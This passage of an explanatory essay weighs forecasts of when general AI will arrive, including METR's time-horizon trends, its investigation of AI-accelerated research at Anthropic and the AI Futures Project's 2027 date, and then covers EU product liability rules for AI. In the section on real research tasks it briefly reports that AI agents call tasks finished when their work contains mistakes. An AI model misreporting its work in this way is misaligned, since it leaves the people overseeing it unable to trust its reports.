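These tests are clear, but they don't measure whether an AI can do most jobs. An AI that outperformed every accountant and lawyer would fail if it couldn't build the model car, and one that passed all four tests might still be unable to run a six-month project. Both questions also require a public announcement, so a secret system would not count.

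Metaculus opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020 and *When will the first general AI system be devised* that August. The Decoder reports that the median date for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020. The median later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that it moved almost 17 years earlier, to January 2026. January 2026 passed without a qualifying system, and the question on weakly general AI was still open that October.

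More recent medians have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | not available | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| February 2026 | not available | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | not available |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The Metaculus date for general AI moved three years later between February 2025 and February 2026, then almost two and a half years earlier by October. The February 2026 date comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and the others from Metaculus itself. These revisions left the date close to where it started, so the latest one gives little reason to expect another like it. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, have so far revised their date in only one direction.

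In October 2026, the middle half of Metaculus's probability for the arrival of general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. LEAP's middle half runs from 2039 to 2065, even excluding the chance of "not before 2100", so the two ranges do not overlap. Their different tests for general AI explain some of the gap. Sceptics may also be less likely to forecast general AI on Metaculus.

Metaculus forecasters also seem to have taken less care than their exact dates suggest. On 26 October, they still put a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI before 23 September. Some may have believed that an existing system qualified, but others had probably not updated their answers. In another question, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28 months between weak general AI and superintelligence. Adding 28 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast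 date for general AI. Different people answered the two questions, and the model car requirement may explain some of the gap, but these dates cannot be read as one consistent forecast.

### Samotsvety's 2041

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record on near-term events, gives a 50% chance of general AI by 2041. Samotsvety (2023) published these figures in January 2023, so the forecasters had not seen GPT-4 or any later model. Some accounts mistakenly date the forecast to January 2026.

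Samotsvety defined general AI by an adversarial Turing test against a human who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of people and can consult experts. The machine passes if at least half of the judges find it more human than at least a third of the human participants. Samotsvety acknowledged that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable, so it asked its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition rather than its exact wording.

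Six of the eight participants chose 50% dates between 2034 and 2039, and the other two chose 2050 and 2060. The published date of 2041 is the mean, which those two late answers raise above the median of 2038.

Samotsvety's average chance of general AI by 2100 was 81%, almost the same as LEAP's 80%, but its chance by 2050 was much higher, at 63% compared with LEAP's 40%. Two Samotsvety forecasters thought a catastrophe might permanently prevent general AI, so they put the chance that it ever arrives at 80% to 90%. The group put the chance of general AI by 2030 at 31%, and thought this would be roughly a fifth higher, or about 37%, without a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan.

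A few months earlier, the group had given general AI a 32% chance by late 2042. The odds for that date had since more than doubled, though Samotsvety calls its older figures "a bit lower". One reason was that its forecasters now relied less on methods such as Laplace's rule and Davidson's priors, though some still gave them substantial weight. They thought more about how AI might progress year by year and what could slow it. They had also spent a lot of time using the latest systems.

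Samotsvety notes that its track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, adds that Samotsvety's members are selected for their interest in AI. One member, Eli Lifland, also works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, so the two groups' dates are not fully independent.

### How forecasters did on questions already settled

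The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions that have since resolved. Participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on MMLU, the mathematics test MATH and the reading test QuALITY.

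AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on the question would be about 0.95 and 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One bad score proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, but these forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

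LEAP has run into the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared several of its forecasts and his own with what happened:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
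|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

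On both benchmarks, Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel, so the typical panellist's error was larger than his.

Todd finds that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. This gives only a rough correction for their forecasts, since the actual time could be anywhere from the predicted time to three times as long. It is also of little use for their forecasts of general AI, which 80,000 Hours criticises for lacking a clear definition. In January 2025, company leaders gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, according to the 80,000 Hours review.

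Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one because he didn't know whether the faster pace would last. He also underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it goes from 10% to 20% in the same time it took to go from 2% to 4%, but he had expected something more like 10% to 12%.

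The first reason also limits what we can conclude from the table. If one unexpected acceleration caused most of the errors, they are one large mistake rather than several independent ones. Todd was also assessing his own forecasts, having argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. However, his main finding is unfavorable to his own numbers as well as other people's, and the institute's separate reviews support it.

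Other forecasters did better, so the panel's failure was not inevitable. In the survey reviewed by Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Most of Todd's fellow panellists expected less than 32% a year later. The survey's forecasts for computer use and software engineering were also fairly close. Its only big error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where respondents expected 62% and the best system reached 82%. The respondents were forecasting over a short period, however, and some may have seen OpenAI's o3 model raise the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

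The newest LEAP forecasts may also be too low. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% success, as measured by the evaluator METR. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

### Do these errors carry over to general AI?

The simplest argument that errors in the short-term forecasts carry over to the long-term ones is that the same people made both. If they underestimated how much AI would improve over 18 months, they probably also underestimate how much it will improve over 20 years, and their date for general AI is too late.

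A good counterargument is that fast progress on benchmarks may be weak evidence of progress on the rest of professional work. Benchmarks consist of short, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check, which makes them convenient for training AI as well as testing it. Much professional work depends instead on goals that change or results that take months to judge.

Their errors also run in different directions. In an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Metaculus forecasters also expected weakly general AI by January 2026, which was too early. Moving every AI forecast earlier because of the benchmark record would have made that error worse.

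Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This is weak evidence for a late arrival of AGI, because economic effects come after capability. Their absence in 2026 fits arrival in 2030 as well as in 2057. Todd himself took AGI by 2030 seriously and still expected the economy to carry on much as normal for a while.

LEAP panellists seem to agree that errors in short-term forecasts should not be carried over to long-term ones. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, AI exceeded many of their forecasts, yet experts raised their average rating of its importance in 2040 by only 0.2 levels, from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030 and the public by 2037. But superforecasters' date for AGI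 is still only three years earlier than the experts'. The panellists may be right to treat short-term and long-term forecasts separately, or they may again be adjusting too slowly.

Mathematics gives the best evidence that the errors can carry over. Todd expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, so he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though full verification could take years. If the proof holds, AI went from succeeding on benchmarks to doing original research very quickly. But mathematicians can check a proof without waiting to see how it works in practice, and few other professions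 can check their work that way.

How much this changes the date depends on how much of the remaining work goes faster. If LEAP experts are right about how much remains to be done, but AI progresses twice as fast as they expect, the 31 years from 2026 to their 50% date of 2057 would shrink to about 15 or 16, moving the date to about 2042. If AI progresses twice as fast only through the first half of that work, the date would be about 2050.

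## The trend forecast that moved to 2027

Most LEAP panellists barely changed their long-range dates when AI beat their short-range forecasts, but the AI Futures Project revises its dates much faster. On 10 November 2026, its forecasters all wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. Less than three months earlier, one of them, Eli Lifland, had a median date of about 2030. The new forecast is the strongest current challenge to a date near 2040, although it relies heavily on one investigation of one company.

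### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR gives AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and works out how long each would take a skilled person. The systems succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A horizon of five hours means that people need five hours for the task, though the AI may finish it in minutes.

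In January 2026, METR (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about three and a half minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The estimated growth rate depends on the starting point chosen for the trend. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, if it kept growing at that rate from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon of one work-year |
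|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | mid-2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | end of 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | end of 2027 |

Nobody knows what horizon would amount to general AI, but the threshold affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. Raising the threshold from one work-year to ten would delay the forecast date by about ten months on the fastest trend and by less than two years on the slowest.

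The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were mostly the same. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

It is now hard to measure the best models with this method because they succeed at nearly every task in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Even for Opus 4.5, the plausible range ran from 170 to 729 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated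 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Some forecasters instead estimate the horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, the horizon at 80% success doubled with about every five additional ECI points. Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate assumes that the relationship between ECI and horizon still holds for models that METR's tasks can no longer measure well.

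### The project's dates since April 2025

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. A scenario is one detailed story about the future, so its dates are not median forecasts. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, the scenario's chart of task lengths projected that AI would complete software tasks several months long by late 2026 and more than a year long by the end of 2027.

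In December 2025 the project moved its dates later, then in April and August 2026 it moved them earlier. Its most recent forecasts use two milestones. The first is the superhuman AI researcher, which only has to take over AI research. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, which would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

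| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| Eli Lifland, before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | median of about 2030 |
| All forecasters, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 |
| All forecasters, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

TED-AI is much closer to what people usually mean by general AI. Headlines about the update mention 2027, but the project's forecasters range from fairly doubtful to fairly confident that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by the end of that year.

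### What METR found at Anthropic

Lifland and colleagues say METR's investigation of Anthropic is the biggest single reason for their new dates. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

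The main measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR therefore thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

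The result depends partly on which models METR counts. METR included unreleased models that outperform anything the public has used. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 without the newest of them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation for the drop is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which makes their scores a worse guide to real ability.

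METR then asked how much of the acceleration came from AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. These could have started the acceleration in late 2025 but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

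Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should, and that even its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

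Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a reason to make its progress look fast. But it also had reasons to make it look slow, because its safety policy requires stronger precautions once AI dramatically accelerates its research, and its risk report of August 2026 had concluded that its models had not reached that point. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

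### Why twice the progress may need ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who made the compute forecast described above, now works at METR but took no part in the investigation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have made the researchers themselves far more than twice as fast.

Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better software. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year. For total growth to double to four units a year while training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to contribute three units, so software progress must triple. If software contributed more of the growth at the start, it would need to speed up by less. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup.

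Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour *L* and experiment compute *E* matter equally, software progress is proportional to √(L × E). With *E* unchanged, tripling progress requires nine times as much labour, and doubling it requires four times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates about ten times as much labour, but this estimate is very uncertain.

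In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that their newest internal model makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra notes that this is close to her own estimate, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and one person's speed differs from a whole company's. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI tools made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

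### How the project gets from METR's estimate to 2027

The AI Futures forecasters first convert METR's numbers into a speed-up caused by AI alone. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7, which matches the figure of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
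|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each additional ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

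Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if AI can keep accelerating its own development through better software, without more computing power. The AI Futures Model, the most elaborate of the six methods, simulates many possible futures in which AI speeds up AI research, each with different assumptions. If the forecasters also require AI to have caused a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later, because the runs that meet both conditions tend to have slower growth.

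The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they mostly use data from the same company and three of them extend a recent acceleration in a straight line or an exponential. If that acceleration turns out to be temporary, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

The February 2027 date also depends on treating an uncertain speed-up as known. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The project gets the new date by keeping only the runs with that speed-up, but METR is not sure of it. Someone who started with a 4% chance would need METR's evidence to be 24 times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one just to consider the two equally probable.

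The surprise is a reason to distrust both the original 4% and the model that produced the February 2027 date. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no firm conclusion. They also warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the overall result.

### Can AI choose what to research?

METR learned that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people rather than working alone. A company that dismissed its researchers would need AI that could also decide what to work on. In the typical run of the AI Futures Model that matches the 1.7 speed-up, AI already has the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

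METR's update of 20 November, ten days after the new forecast, gives some reason to doubt this. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI capabilities, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI on mathematics and code by automatically checking its answers, as Newsroom America notes, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

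The test is limited because METR used public models, which are weaker than the ones inside Anthropic, and because designing evaluations is only one kind of research. Still, it is more direct evidence about taste than the benchmark scores, and it favours the later dates in the table over February 2027.

### What happens on real research tasks

Naam makes the most detailed case against the trend forecasts. He compares them with data published by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. He puts the time horizon at 80% success at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and impossible requests. Estimates based on the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

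METR had warned that an expert in a field might do tasks in that field up to ten times as fast as the general programmers METR used for comparison. A difference of that size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is more than thirtyfold. The rest is probably because real work is messier than a benchmark.

Even this large gap does not by itself move the forecast back to 2040. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the horizon has to double about 13 times to reach 2,000 hours. At METR's doubling times, it would get there between late 2029 and the autumn of 2033. The horizon at 80% success would have to double only about once a year for this to take until 2040. The argument therefore depends mostly on how fast real-world performance is improving.

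Naam finds that it is improving much more slowly than the forecasts imply, at least at 80% success between June and October 2026. At lower success rates, OpenAI's data look different. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these figures for work that agents finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
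|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that level of success, the length of tasks they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's trend since 2019. AI seems to be getting better at completing long tasks some of the time, while its reliability improves slowly. A researcher who can check the results still gains a lot from an agent that fails half the time, so Naam's figures are compatible with METR's estimate of a doubled pace. The figures are harder to reconcile with a company relying on AI alone within a year.

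Success rates also differ between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs its models for users. Agents also report tasks as finished when the work contains mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

### Does the feedback keep going?

Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the forecasters predict, general AI could still be far away if AI's improvements to itself soon become too hard to find. Suppose a new model doubles the total research effort. If the next improvement of the same size requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, it will arrive in three quarters of the time, and progress will accelerate. If it requires 2.5 times as much work, it will take 25% longer than the last one, and progress will slow despite the doubled effort.

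METR's findings persuaded Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, that AI will automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but made him only moderately more confident that runaway progress will follow. The findings count against economists who thought a shortage of compute would already prevent extra research labour from having much effect. However, such a shortage may appear later, which he has always considered more likely. Some new methods may also work only in very large training runs, and researchers cannot discover those by thinking faster.

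METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Twelve months is also too short to test a forecast of general AI in 2040. Someone who holds that forecast can accept very fast progress through 2027 and still expect it to slow around 2030, when Crox and others think the cost of data centres will become a serious constraint.

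AI may also have caused less of the recent acceleration than METR thinks. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but companies also spend money on experiments and staff. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier. If we use the figure of 1.4 for all developers and keep METR's 80%, AI has sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3, much less than the 1.7 the AI Futures Project relies on.

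Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before they answer. A discovery like this can raise the pace for a while without starting a feedback loop that keeps progress accelerating. But reasoning models first appeared in 2024, so they cannot easily explain why Anthropic sped up again in late 2025.

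A forecast of general AI around 2040 needs only one of these objections to hold, if it limits progress strongly enough. But the doubts about METR's estimate support a 2040 forecast less than they may seem to. If AI has sped up research by only 1.3 times, a superhuman AI researcher may arrive in 2030 instead of 2027, which was roughly Lifland's view before the report. For general AI to take until 2040, progress would have to slow considerably from its present pace.

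### From an AI researcher to general AI

A superhuman AI researcher is not yet general AI, but forecasters think the feedback loop could lead from one to the other. A company could run many copies of the AI researcher and have them work on whatever AI still does badly. thezvi, a blogger who follows these forecasts, expects TED-AI or superintelligence to follow quickly. The AI Futures Project seems to agree, because its 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 leaves very little time between the two milestones.

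The argument is strongest for work on a computer, where AI researchers can create practice tasks and check the results quickly. It is weaker for physical work, which needs robots, and for work whose results take months or years to judge, although an AI might learn a lot from records of past decisions.

The AI Impacts date of 2042 is for HLMI, which is a stricter standard than TED-AI, so TED-AI in 2028 would not contradict it. A reader who accepts the AI Futures forecast could reasonably expect HLMI several years after TED-AI, though probably well before 2042 if superhuman engineers are working on better robots by then.

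Slow adoption is a weaker reason to keep 2040 as the forecast date for general AI, because it would delay the effects on employment but not the system's arrival.

METR's report alarmed thezvi, but he does not accept the new date. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

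### A late date by choice

The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues published it partly to bring one about. They want the whole industry to pause, because they do not think companies can make a superhuman AI researcher safe in time. If governments or companies take their advice and no such system appears in 2027, we will not know whether the forecast was right.

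The chance of a slowdown matters as much as the pace of research to anyone who needs the actual date. Suppose general AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 40%, the overall chance of arrival by 2035 is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10%, or 52%. If the chance of a slowdown rises to 60%, the overall chance falls to 38%, and the date at which it reaches 50% moves beyond 2035, even though nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

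In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Meanwhile, METR found that the pace of Anthropic's research had roughly doubled. A slowdown would have to last many years to delay general AI from the late 2020s to 2040. A pause of a few months by one company would barely affect the date.

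The AI Futures Project also uses the year 2040, in the title of *AI 2040: Plan A*. Lifland and colleagues refer readers to that plan for the international agreement they want after an industry-wide pause. The plan is for a world that has chosen to go slowly, so its date is not the project's forecast of when general AI would arrive if companies continued at their present pace, and it does not support the surveys and compute models that also point to 2040.

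## European product liability and its time limits

Lawmakers also plan around assumed dates, though they rarely attach probabilities to them. In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose a law on the legal questions about robotics and AI "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years". Ten to 15 years from that date is early 2027 to early 2032.

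The members treated general AI as more distant. They noted a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity", but gave no date. Researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey also thought it was far off, giving it a 50% chance by 2061. Several newer forecasts fall inside the Parliament's period. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the Metaculus median for general AI is November 2030. The latest AI Impacts date of 2042 and the LEAP panel's 2057 fall outside that period.

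The members worried that robots able to learn would behave unpredictably, and that ordinary rules might then not identify anyone who had to pay for the harm. They asked the Commission to study several remedies, including compulsory insurance like that for cars and a fund for uninsured harm. They also asked it to consider, for the long run, a special legal status that would make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. For the time being, a human had to be responsible. The status alone would not compensate anybody, because an electronic person could pay only if someone had given it money or insurance.

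The resolution also shows how early rules can fit badly. Its definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", meaning some kind of body. Most forecasters now expect AI to master office work, which it can do entirely from a data centre, before physical work.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2020 the European Parliament voted for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a milder AI Liability Directive, which would have kept the ordinary rule that an injured person must show fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have presumed that the defendant's conduct caused the harm, unless the defendant showed otherwise, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the proposal, reports that work stopped until the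 EU adopted its AI Act, a separate law on AI safety, and resumed in 2024.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw its AI liability proposal. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October, about three years after making the proposal. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and that it would consider whether to present a new one or try another approach, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a notice from EAPIL, an association of private international lawyers.

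Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, also argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This is a good argument for a regulation, an EU law that applies directly in every member country, but a weaker one for having no EU rule at all, because national fault rules already differ. A study for the Parliament had recommended a regulation in September 2024.

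The Commission announced its plan soon after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised Europe's AI rules at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May 2025 a parliamentary committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. Neither of the Commission's arguments was about how soon AI would become more capable.

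### Software as a product

Alongside the failed proposal, the Commission proposed new rules on defective products, which became law as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces the 1985 product liability directive. A directive is an EU law that member countries must turn into national law by a deadline, in this case 9 December 2026.

The new rules apply to products that companies put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. Some law firms, including Jones Day in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, give the date as "after December 9". The EU corrected the directive's wording on this point in May 2026. The correction matters for products put on the market on 9 December itself, because the old rules cover only products put on the market before that day.

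A model that went on sale in November 2026 remains under the 1985 rules, even if it hurts someone in 2030. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out that the two sets of rules will therefore run side by side for a time. The old rules have a ten-year long-stop, so no new claims can be brought under them after December 2036.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes strict liability, but an injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive treats software as a product, and its preamble makes clear that this includes AI systems that customers use over the internet, and that AI developers count as manufacturers. If a developer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

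The directive leaves out a lot of the harm that general AI could do:

- Only people can claim, so a company that AI puts out of business cannot.
- They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses or discrimination. They also cannot claim for property or data that they use for work, although property with mixed private and professional use is covered.
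- Free and open-source software falls outside the directive unless someone supplies it commercially.
- Information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether harmful advice from a chatbot is a defect in the software or merely bad information.

The second exclusion is particularly important for AI that does office work, whose mistakes often cost money without injuring anyone. A family that lost its savings by following a model's investment advice could not recover them under this directive, but might have a claim under national law.

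The directive also applies to a general AI only once the developer puts it on the EU market or uses it commercially in the EU. It would not apply to the first general AI while a company used it only inside a Californian laboratory. A forecast of when the first general AI will exist therefore gives the earliest date on which the directive's time limits could start, and they will probably start later.

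### Proving that an AI system is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product is affected by any ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. However, a product is not defective merely because a better one comes out later, so a safer general AI would not by itself make older models defective.

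Proving a defect in a large AI model could be impossible for someone who has no access to it. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
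- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the court finds that a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, it presumes that the defect caused the harm. In very complex cases, the court may presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. Claimants suing over an AI system do not have to explain how the system works to qualify for this second presumption. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

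A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Under the EU directive, control includes the ability to supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time, so it will usually keep control until it switches the model off. The directive does not require the developer to supply updates, but the developer can be liable if their absence makes the model unsafe.

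The 1985 directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, provided the cap was at least 70 million euros, according to a European Commission report on the old rules. The new directive forbids caps on compensation. But a right to unlimited compensation is worth little if the manufacturer is bankrupt. Countries may set up schemes to pay victims in that case, but do not have to, and the new directive does not include the compulsory insurance that the European Parliament suggested in 2017.

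### A model that goes on sale in February 2027

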